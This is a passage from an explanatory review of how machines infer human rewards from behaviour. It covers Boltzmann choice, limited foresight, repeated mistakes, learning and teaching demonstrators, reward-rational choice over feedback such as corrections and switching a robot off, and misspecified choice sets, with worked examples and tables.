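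The other two tasks used records of real people, and the gains were tiny or absent. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours to a partner, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about how the partner would interpret a word. In chess, the budget is the size of the search tree. The comparison model for chess varied how strongly the search favours moves that people habitually play, rather than varying β. Both tasks have a known aim, so they test prediction, not reward inference. The fitted budgets still look sensible. They were larger for stronger chess players and slower games, and the weakest pairs in the colour game seemed not to reason about their partner at all.

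### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

A person may look further ahead on an empty road than with a lorry bearing down on them. Kim and colleagues use nearly the same sum, but the weights depend on the situation:

P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) · π_h(a | s)

Each π_h is the policy of a planner that looks h steps ahead. h could be 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. The researchers trained each planner towards a softmax of its own Q-values, so Boltzmann noise remains at every depth.

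Intermediate versions show where the model's advantage over unlimited foresight came from:

| Human model | Pedestrians' actions predicted | Drivers' actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each crossing or drive | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |

Letting foresight change from moment to moment added 3.0 points for pedestrians and 4.3 for drivers. For pedestrians, most of the improvement came from limiting foresight to a single depth.

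Kim and colleagues learned the reward while giving every depth equal weight, then froze it and fitted the weights for each situation. The moment-to-moment variation therefore couldn't affect the inferred reward, which may be one reason their rewards were so similar to those of the standard method. They also tried fitting the reward and weights together, but the predictions got worse.

In this model, the fitted depth depends partly on how far ahead a person looks and partly on how much the planner relies on an imperfect learned estimate of the reward beyond its h steps. If that estimate were perfect, the planner would learn to do the same thing at any depth.

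Kim and colleagues compared the fitted depths with answers to personality questionnaires. Pedestrians whose depth varied less tended to be more anxious (correlation −0.30, p = 0.03), but the link weakened after controlling for their scores in the game (p = 0.11). More impulsive drivers changed depth more when a car was close ahead (correlation 0.42, p = 0.003, controlling for score), but the measure of this change reproduced poorly when the researchers retrained the model.

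### Mistakes that repeat

A man walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. An observer who already knows his reward and uses the Boltzmann model will still predict route B on the fifth day. The model assumes that each choice in a given situation is independent of earlier choices, so the four identical mistakes don't change the prediction.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use this example to argue for putting the exponential on whole policies:

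P(π) ∝ P₀(π) · exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. The starting distribution P₀ describes how consistent people are before reward is taken into account, and the parameter α controls that consistency. When α is small, most people nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. The man in effect draws one policy and sticks to it, so each of his actions gives the observer evidence about which one he drew.

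If a person repeatedly chooses between two routes, the ordinary Boltzmann model might give the worse one a chance of 1 in 6, or 17 per cent, whatever the person chose before. With the same β and values, and Laidlaw and Dragan's setting of α = 0.2, the policy version starts at 25 per cent. Its prediction rises to 74 per cent after the person takes the worse route once, and to 87 per cent after they take it twice.

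Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to later work, but the formula implies a drastic change in how much an observer can learn from repeated choices. In the example of the woman choosing between the park and the high street, the observer now does not know which she prefers. Under the ordinary model with the same numbers, every walk through the park multiplies the odds that she likes quiet by 5, so ten walks give almost 10 million to 1. Under the policy version, the first walk gives about 3 to 1, and no number of further walks at that corner can take the odds above 5 to 1, because she may have settled into the wrong habit and more walks there cannot rule that out. To learn more, the observer has to see her choose somewhere else.

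Policies far outnumber routes, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution. They train a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy, and reward it for producing policies that are varied and earn points. A second network is trained to predict actions on thousands of simulated games played by those policies, and neither network uses human data.

They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a network trained to copy human play, even though it could learn only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. This comparison slightly overstates the policy version's advantage over the Boltzmann model, because players spend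 most of their time standing still. With those moments removed, the Boltzmann model predicted better than before but still worse than the policy version.

Laidlaw and Dragan then trained robot partners, each to play well with people who behave as one of the human models predicts. Partners trained with the policy version scored higher than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model in every kitchen, and came close to partners trained on human recordings. In these tests, a network that imitated recorded players stood in for the human. Earlier research had found that scores with such a stand-in tracked scores with real people.

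Robots that remembered their partner's earlier actions performed about as well as robots that saw only the current moment, which is unexpected if the benefit comes from noticing a partner's repeated mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with memory are harder to train. Another possibility is that the benefit came from practising with many different partners and had little to do with adapting to the current one.

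### People who are still learning

A newcomer's mistakes fade over time, whereas habits last. Ramachandran and Amir's conditions are that the person follows a fixed policy and does not explore. Somebody trying out films to discover which genres they like breaks both. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can prove about such a person's reward under two assumptions about how people learn.

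The weaker assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the total reward she misses by not always taking the best option grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes. Her average loss per choice therefore shrinks towards zero. The assumption doesn't otherwise limit which mistakes she makes or when.

An observer can then find good options by copying her. Each day, they guess that whatever she chose yesterday is worth 1 and everything else 0. By acting on that guess, they repeat her losses one day late, and add the loss from a blind guess on the first day. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 more than the limit on hers. In a task with many situations, the observer copies her last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

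But copying does not reveal how much she likes anything, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no other method is guaranteed to reveal it. If she takes the park route every day, she has no regret whether she likes only that route or likes every route equally. Any guess about how much she likes each route is therefore wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of those cases.

The stronger assumption brings back the exponential. On day t she chooses with probability

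P_t(a) ∝ exp(β · R̂_t(a))

where R̂_t is her own current estimate of the rewards, which becomes accurate over time. The observer counts how often she has taken each option so far and finds the rewards for which a Boltzmann chooser would show those frequencies. With two options, the inferred gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, divided by β.

Suppose a newcomer chooses at random for ten mornings and then chooses the park five times in six. With β = 1, the true reward gap is 1.61. If the choices split in the expected proportions, the observer infers a gap of 0.69 after 20 mornings, 1.39 after 100 and 1.59 after 1,000. The early random choices stay in the data, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as later choices accumulate.

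Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the total error in her estimates grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error goes to zero. The bound is looser the less often she picks her least common option, because the observer has little evidence about options she rarely picks. They conjecture that an observer could match her choice probabilities without that penalty.

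The guarantee depends on knowing β, because observing more choices cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards. The model also counts deliberate exploration as noise, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality does not model exploration. They prove theorems but do not test them on people.

### What a designer has to know first

These models need different information before they can start, and all but one keep an exponential somewhere:

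| Model | What the designer supplies | Where the exponential remains |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs (Reddy and colleagues) | Tasks with known rewards, and the true effects of actions | Every action |
| Limited search (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | A short list of goals, a search method and the usual range of budgets | The search, not the actions |
| Unknown search budget (Jacob and colleagues) | A search method for each task | Actions in the maze, but not moves in chess |
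| Changing foresight (Kim and colleagues) | A list of possible depths | Every planner's actions |
| Repeated mistakes (Laidlaw and Dragan) | β, α and, in their tests, the reward itself | Whole policies |
| No-regret learner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Only that average losses vanish | Nowhere |
| Boltzmann learner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | β, and that the person's estimates become accurate | Every action |

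The no-regret model assumes the least about how the person thinks, but its observer learns only which option is best. The other models can recover more, but only if the designer has described the person's thinking well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this by simulating people who judged their distance from the goal differently than the observer assumed. In the word-building puzzle, they judged it more crudely, and the share of correct top guesses fell from 87 to 43 per cent, although part of that drop came from the crude planners behaving more erratically. In the gem maze, they judged it better, and accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent.

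## What if the person is trying to teach the machine?

The people in the models so far may plan badly, hold false beliefs or still be learning, but they all act as they would if nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may choose actions partly to influence what the machine infers.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. A *literal* human acts only to get reward. If the grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, she takes each half the time. A *pedagogic* human also acts to show the observer what the reward is, so she walks on the grass whenever it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both humans keep to the pavement.

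Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, lowers its probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The literal robot learns too little if she is in fact teaching, and the pedagogic robot can become certain of something false if she is literal and happened to take the pavement.

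### A reward for being understood

The literal human follows the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_r(s, a)).

For the pedagogic human, Milli and Dragan use a model from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. It adds a second term to the reward r at each step, and the person then chooses by softmax on the new total:

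r′ = r + κ · (b_after(r) − b_before(r))

P(a | s, b, r) ∝ exp(β · Q_r′(s, b, a))

Here b(r) is the probability a literal observer assigns to the true reward function, before and after seeing the step. The parameter κ sets how much the person cares about raising that probability, and at κ = 0 the person is literal. If the person doesn't discount the future, the gains in belief along a route add up to the final belief minus the initial belief. So even someone who plans perfectly would give up at most κ points of task reward to teach.

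When the grass is allowed, walking on it raises the literal robot's belief in the truth from 1/2 to 1, and taking the pavement lowers it to 1/3. The difference is 2/3. With β = 1 and κ = 6, the odds of her choosing the grass are exp(4), or 55 to 1. With κ = 1 they are only 1.9 to 1.

The two models therefore differ in what counts as an error. A detour that brings no reward is a mistake if the human is literal, but it may be intentional if the human is pedagogic.

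### Why a person would teach

The κ model assumes that the person wants to be understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives that motive from a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, so the person teaches only because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both.

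In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

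Over both turns, making one of each gives a total reward of 51, making two staples gives 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips gives 92θ. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A literal human does so only when θ is exactly 0.5, so acting like an expert is not always the best reply to a robot that expects an expert.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map with several areas of high reward. The literal demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher also visited another good area. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after watching the teacher, even though it used maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that nobody is teaching. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β. At a very high β, many reward functions lead to the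 same best route, so the teacher can't show the robot which one is correct.

### What people do when they teach

Real people also change their behaviour when they are teaching someone. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), recruited 60 people online to cross a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. Every participant knew which colours were safe. Half simply played. The other half knew that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would share that person's winnings.

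Players took short routes. Teachers visited a wider variety of safe colours and kept to coloured tiles even when white ones, which were always safe, were available. They also walked in loops and returned to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for players. Looping makes sense under the κ model because each pass over a coloured tile gives a literal observer more evidence that it is safe. The two groups still earned about the same number of points.

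Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to an ordinary IRL program, which recovered the reward functions better from the teachers' routes. A machine can therefore benefit from teaching even if its algorithm doesn't account for it.

### Which mistake costs more?

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to risk one of the two mistakes. Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that bears on the choice. Let H0 be the literal human and R0 the robot that does best with her. H1 is a pedagogic human who does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, and R1 is the robot that does best with H1. U is the payoff that the person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then

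U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

1. The first step holds because R1 is the best robot for H1, so R0 cannot beat it.
2. The second holds because H1 does at least as well as H0 with the literal robot.
3. The third holds because R0 is the best robot for H0.

The two mismatched pairs have the second and last payoffs in the chain, so a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching.

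The grass example shows how large the differences are. Suppose β = 1 and κ = 6, as before, and nobody ever walks on forbidden grass. A robot that ignored the demonstration would have a log loss of 0.69.

| Person | Robot's assumption | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.05 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.21 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1.02 |

With a literal walker, the pedagogic robot would have done better not to look.

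The proof requires each robot to be the best possible one for its kind of human, which means that its model of the human must be right, including the noise. It also requires that trying to teach the literal robot doesn't make it do worse, so the second step would fail if a clumsy teacher confused the robot. The proof doesn't require Boltzmann choice or perfect teaching.

Even when these conditions hold, the ranking doesn't determine which robot to build, because the two mismatches involve different people. A designer has to compare what the pedagogic robot gains with teachers against what it loses with everyone else, and the proof doesn't limit either amount. For example, under this ranking the pedagogic robot could have a payoff of 100 with a teacher and 55 with a literal person, while the literal robot has 60 and 59. The pedagogic robot would then gain 40 with each teacher and lose 4 with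 each literal person, so it would be the better choice even if only one person in ten taught.

### Literal reading of real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated the probabilities after every step and guessed the most probable function at the end. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with players than the literal robot was with teachers.

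More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate when people were teaching. The difference was not statistically significant, but in theory the pedagogic robot should have been more accurate. It was more accurate when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones who followed the κ model exactly. So the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model.

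Perhaps some of the teachers weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model fitted 70.0 per cent of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model fitted 89.7 per cent of the players better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70 per cent followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed.

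They also tried a model in which each person makes a fraction α of their moves as a teacher and the rest literally. The best single α for the whole group was 0.5, and with it the pedagogic robot's accuracy was 97 per cent in simulation. But people varied widely, and with a separate α for each person its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

Individual variation therefore accounts for a drop of about ten points. The pedagogic robot still beat the literal one in simulation after that drop, so this variation can't explain why it failed to do so with real people. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified, and the literal robot was less sensitive to those departures.

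Part of the problem may be the pedagogic model's parameters. Milli and Dragan describe the model as tuned to human data, but they took the parameters from a 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, who chose them because the simulated routes looked comparable to human ones. The test is therefore stronger evidence against this version of the model than against pedagogic reading in general.

### Predicting well and inferring badly

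The robot inferred rewards no better with the α = 0.5 mixture than with the pure pedagogic model, although the mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model. Mixing even 1 per cent of one model into the other improved its predictions a lot, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some moves that people make.

Milli and Dragan prove that a model can even predict behaviour better and infer rewards worse. Their proof uses abstract symbols, but it works equally well with nine walkers. Three like quiet, of whom two take the park and one takes the towpath. Six like shops, of whom two take the towpath and four take the high street. Two human models assign these probabilities:

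| Model | Walker likes | Park | Towpath | High street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | Shops | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Quiet | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | Shops | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 gives the nine choices a probability of (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³, and model 2 gives them (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵. Model 1 predicts the choices better, since it gives them four times the probability.

We can compare their inferences by starting with even odds for each walker and multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the nine true preferences. Under both models, choosing the park or the high street reveals the walker's preference with certainty, so only the three people on the towpath affect the comparison. Model 1 gives each of their true preferences a probability of 1/2, which multiplies to 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives 1/3 to the one who likes quiet and 2/3 to each of the two who like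 shops, which multiplies to 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 therefore infers better.

The paper prints the second figure as (1/3) · (2/3)³, which equals 8/81, or 0.099, and would reverse the conclusion. The exponent appears to be a mistake, since only two of the towpath walkers like shops. With an exponent of 2, the proof works.

This example depends on a wrong prior, though. Model 1 matches the walkers' actual frequencies exactly. It infers worse only because the prior is one half when two thirds of the group like shops, and model 2's error happens to compensate. With the correct prior, model 1 would also score 4/27. A wrong prior can't be what went wrong for the pedagogic robot, because every participant demonstrated each of the eight reward functions once, so equal prior probabilities were correct.

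Even with a correct prior, a model that predicts a person's actions better can be worse for inferring her reward. Suppose a woman takes the route she prefers three times in four and always walks on the left side of the road. One model predicts the left side correctly but gives the two routes equal chances whichever she prefers, so it assigns every walk she takes a probability of 1/2. Another gives the routes the right chances but treats the side of the road as a coin toss, so it never assigns a walk more than 3/8. The first model predicts every walk better, but it can't be used to infer which route she prefers. Inference depends only on how the probability of an action changes from one reward to another, and a model can predict well by being accurate about other things, such as the side of the road.

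Milli and Dragan therefore suggest fitting human models directly for accurate reward inference. This is harder to compute, because the denominator in Bayes' rule includes every possible reward, and it requires data from people whose rewards the designer already knows.

### The case for reading people as teachers

If people do teach as the model assumes, a robot that expects them to can do far better. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a person and a robot cooking together when only the person knew the recipe. The simulated person makes Boltzmann choices based on how well the pair will do, which depends on what the robot will learn from each action. She gets no separate reward for being understood.

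In one case she wants soup, but the robot starts by thinking she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. The pedagogic robot sees the same actions but reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to confirm it, so it switches to soup.

With four recipes, the pairs cooked the right dish this often:

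| Person's β | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Infinite | 71% | 100% |

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage in cooking tasks with different numbers of recipes. Both the person and the robot change in these comparisons, so they match the first and third payoffs in Milli and Dragan's ranking. They don't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation, or what would happen if the person were literal. The simulated people also behave exactly as the robot expects, which real teachers did not do.

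A person and the robot they are teaching also need a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object is the natural code, but pressing red for the blue one works just as well if both sides expect it. If the robot assumed the opposite code from the person, it would fetch the wrong object every time. People usually find the obvious convention without discussion, but the equations don't determine which one it is.

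Better evidence for pedagogic reading comes from human observers. In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed 464 of the recorded routes to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Some participants knew only that they were watching a partner, while others were also told that the partner was trying to show them the colours. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high for a teacher's route as for a player's. Being told to expect teaching raised the odds by a factor of 1.14, which was just statistically significant.

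If observers gained by interpreting the routes as lessons, they should have gained more from teachers' routes than from players', and players' routes should have misled them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, found no such interaction (p = 0.52). Perhaps people are better than Milli and Dragan's robot at noticing when a route isn't meant as a lesson, or perhaps the instruction made them watch more carefully.

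A robot could also avoid committing to either assumption. The 2020 paper includes an observer that infers both the reward and whether the person intends to teach. It learned more from teachers than from players, and it gave teachers a higher probability of trying to be informative, though only by about 9 percentage points on average. Language models seem slow to make this kind of adjustment. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), they mostly kept inferring unstated meaning from a speaker who meant instructions literally, even after feedback that this was a mistake.

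Some demonstrations make no sense as literal attempts to earn reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), demonstrators reached towards the place where an object should go without picking it up. A trained program inferred the reward anyway. Robots trained on that inferred reward scored 0.82 for how close they got to the goal, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true reward. Methods that copied the gesture scored zero or less.

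### Teachers who lose track of the learner

The κ model assumes that the teacher knows what the learner currently believes. Real teachers have to guess, and in two studies from 2026, researchers tried to help them guess better. This is close to Milli and Dragan's recommendation to make robots easier to teach instead of making them read more into people's actions.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual learner a hidden rule for sorting cards by colour, shape, number or fill. They expected teachers to keep showing cards typical of the rule and neglect cards that would rule out alternatives. For example, someone teaching that red cards go left and blue cards go right might keep sorting red and blue cards without checking whether the learner thinks the rule is about shape. This would be a systematic error, which the κ model can represent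 only as random noise.

Their learner keeps an estimate of what the teacher thinks it has learned. When that estimate differs from what it has actually learned, it reports its guess about what the teacher is trying to convey and names an alternative it hasn't ruled out. In a study of 30 people, this feedback led teachers to choose significantly more informative cards. The comparison learners could also give two statements at a time, so the improvement didn't come merely from more feedback. The study measured how well people taught a rule, though, and didn't test how well a machine inferred a reward.

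*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies teaching in reward learning. A machine has to choose which two options to ask about before it has the answer, so its question can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A teacher who already knows the answer can choose a pair that rules out three quarters. In simulation, a teacher who knew the learner's exact beliefs needed about half as many rounds as a learner asking its own questions.

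Much of that advantage disappears when the teacher's knowledge of the machine goes out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni describe a family teaching a robot to lay the table over a week. One person teaches it about cutlery on Monday, another corrects where the mugs go on Thursday, and the first then returns and repeats the lesson about mugs. To prevent this, their robot shows the returning teacher two options, ranked by a preference it has already learned. It estimates what the teacher believes about it and picks the pair that best corrects that belief.

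Mirenzi and Admoni tested this on 101 people who took turns with a simulated second teacher. When the robot made targeted statements, its final estimate was closer to the true reward than when it said nothing or summarised its average belief. When they counted only the improvement from the participants' own turns, targeted statements still did better than silence but not better than the summary. The robot interpreted each pair literally, keeping the rewards that agreed with it and inferring nothing from the teacher's choice to show that pair instead of another.

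## Can one choice model read every kind of feedback?

People also show a robot what they want by pushing its arm aside, praising it or switching it off. A button press has no reward of its own, so the Boltzmann formula has nothing to work on. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating all such feedback as *reward-rational choice*, which adds two things to the formula. The *choice set* C contains the options that the observer assumes the person chose from. The *grounding function* ψ turns each option into something the robot could do, because the reward function scores only robot behaviour. The probability of option c is then

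P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | That path |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | That path |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
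| Switching off | Press the button or leave it alone | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot understands | Any path that obeys it, all equally likely |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |
| Praise or blame | Praise, blame | What the robot did, or what the person expected of it |
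| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Any past behaviour that would have left it so, all equally likely |

The information in a piece of feedback depends on the alternatives the person could have chosen. If both paths in a comparison reach the goal, the person's choice between them gives no information about how much the goal is worth. A demonstration does give that information, because the person could have taken a path that never reaches the goal.

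The alternatives can also correct an overly literal reading. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but an owner who wanted that could have said "Stay there". Suppose the robot understands only these two instructions, and "Do not go into the water" allows it either to stand still or to walk round the water. The action the owner wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. With β = 5, she says "Do not go into the water" 92 per cent of the time if she wants the robot to walk round and 8 per cent of the time if she wants it to stay, so hearing that instruction favours walking round by 12 to 1.

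### Switching off a robot near a rug

A robot beside a rug plans to cross three squares of it and then reach a goal worth 2. An observer thinks the owner is equally likely to lose 1 for each step the robot spends on the rug or to not care about the rug. The owner switches the robot off.

Switching off stands for staying beside the rug, which is worth 0. Carrying on is worth −3 + 2 = −1 if she minds the rug, and 2 if she doesn't. With β = 1, the chance that she presses the button is 0.73 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. A press is therefore 6.1 times as likely if she minds, so seeing one raises the probability that she minds from 0.5 to 0.86, and the robot can use that to avoid rugs elsewhere. The two options come from the off-switch game, an earlier model of whether a robot would let a person stop it.

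Suppose she reacts one step late, when the robot is already on the rug. Switching off then means the robot spends the remaining three steps there. If she minds, switching off is worth −3 and carrying on is worth −2 + 2 = 0, so the chance that she presses is only 0.05. If she doesn't mind, the chance is still 0.12. A press would therefore favour "she doesn't mind" by 2.5 to 1.

A designer could fix this by letting the button stand for someone lifting the robot off the rug. Another option is a different likelihood, such as the one that Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use for stops. They make the chance of a stop depend on the robot's mistakes so far:

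chance of a stop now = 1 − exp(−λ · accumulated loss)

The loss is how much worse each action was than the best one available, with older mistakes counting less, and λ measures how unforgiving the person is. If λ = 1 and stepping onto the rug is worth 1 less than going round it, the chance of a stop is 63 per cent. If she doesn't mind the rug and the robot has made no other mistake, the chance is zero. A late press is now evidence that she minds the rug, as it should be. But an early press, before the robot has done anything wrong, has probability zero under this model, so it can't represent someone who stops the robot because she expects a mistake. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) keeps the original choice between a halted path and the planned one.

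### Combining signals

The observer combines different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind if necessary. Suppose the owner of the rug also sees two paths to the goal, one across three squares of rug and one round it, and picks the path round it. She does this 95 per cent of the time if she minds the rug and half the time if she doesn't, so her choice favours the hypothesis that she minds by 1.9 to 1. Combined with the early button press, this brings the odds that she minds to 11.7 to 1.

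Multiplying is valid only if the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the reward is known, one signal gives no further information about the other. If she wrongly believes the robot's wheels are muddy, that belief could explain both the press and the comparison, and the observer would count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

In a worked example where the designer made no mistakes, Jeon and colleagues combined three kinds of feedback for a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. The designer's hand-written reward worked in two training scenes, but so did many other rewards, some of which brought the arm too close to the person or the table in new scenes. Adding one improved path and one comparison left only rewards that produced the right path in all four scenes.

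When the human models are wrong, signals can contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Perhaps she is trying to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation. Suppose an observer who also considers soup uses these likelihoods:

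| Alice wants | Chance she asks for toast | Chance she eats cake | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Soup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

With equal priors, the observer concludes that Alice probably wants soup, which neither signal suggested. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would prefer the observer to become less certain. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, their assistant should treat every trade-off between price and time as possible, and ask her. But a broader set of possible rewards gives the assistant less guidance on what to do before she answers.

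In simulations, Baur and colleagues found that multiplying likelihoods could work despite some errors in the robot's model of the human. The robot learned from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in small grid worlds. When the model was wrong about comparisons, ratings or stops, the robot kept at least 90 per cent of its performance in the two grids they highlight. When the model underestimated the noise in demonstrations, the robot kept only 38 to 50 per cent, although there was just one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A demonstration probably has so much influence because the formula treats each of its steps as a separate choice.

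Combining kinds of feedback doesn't always help, even when the models are right. In a simulated lunar lander, Baur and colleagues' robot scored 94 with all four kinds of feedback and 116 with demonstrations alone, on a scale where 100 matches training on the true reward. Fitting a separate reward to each kind and averaging them did worse, at 60. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) also averaged rewards learned separately from six kinds of simulated feedback. The average matched the best single kind on one simulated walking task and did no better than a typical single kind on another.

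### What to ask next, and what the person chose to say

Since every kind of feedback has a likelihood, a robot can also compare different kinds of questions and ask the one it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It learns nothing about the reward from a question that the person would answer the same way under every reward.

In grid-world simulations with 50 reward functions, Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose whether to ask a simulated person for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, but comparisons became better once only a few candidate reward functions remained. The simulated people never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues later found that when people do make mistakes, the better choice also depends on how reliable they are.

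If the person can choose what kind of feedback to give, that choice is evidence too. Jeon and colleagues call it *meta-choice* and model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, with probability exponential in β₀ times the reward she can expect from it, and then picks an option within that kind.

Suppose the owner could also have pushed the robot to a narrow part of the rug, where it would cross one square and reach the goal. The observer wants to know whether she minds the rug a little (1 per step) or a lot (5 per step). If the observer considers only the button, an early press favours "a lot" by 1.4 to 1, since the owner would probably press it in either case. But if she minded only a little, pushing the robot would have been better than pressing the button. Taking this into account raises the odds to 5.9 to 1 when both βs equal 1.

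This works only if she compared pressing the button with pushing the robot. She may have pressed the button because it was nearer, or because she didn't know the robot could learn from a push. In simulations, a robot that assumed the person had chosen the kind of feedback deliberately did much worse when the person had picked it at random. As long as the choice was at least somewhat deliberate, getting β₀ wrong did little harm. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

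### Options the person never had

In a comparison, the robot knows the choice set because it showed the person both options. For most other feedback, it has to guess what the choice set was. For example, a person giving a demonstration can search through far more paths than a robot could list for them, but the robot never sees which paths they considered.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. Suppose a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, and starts with equal odds that they prefer the flashy one or the cheaper one, in either case by 1 unit of reward. With β = 1, the odds that they prefer the flashy packet rise to 2.7 to 1 after one purchase and 22,000 to 1 after ten. But the correct choice set contains only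 the flashy packet, so the purchases reveal nothing about which of the two they prefer. The same error occurred with the walker who never considered the distant shop.

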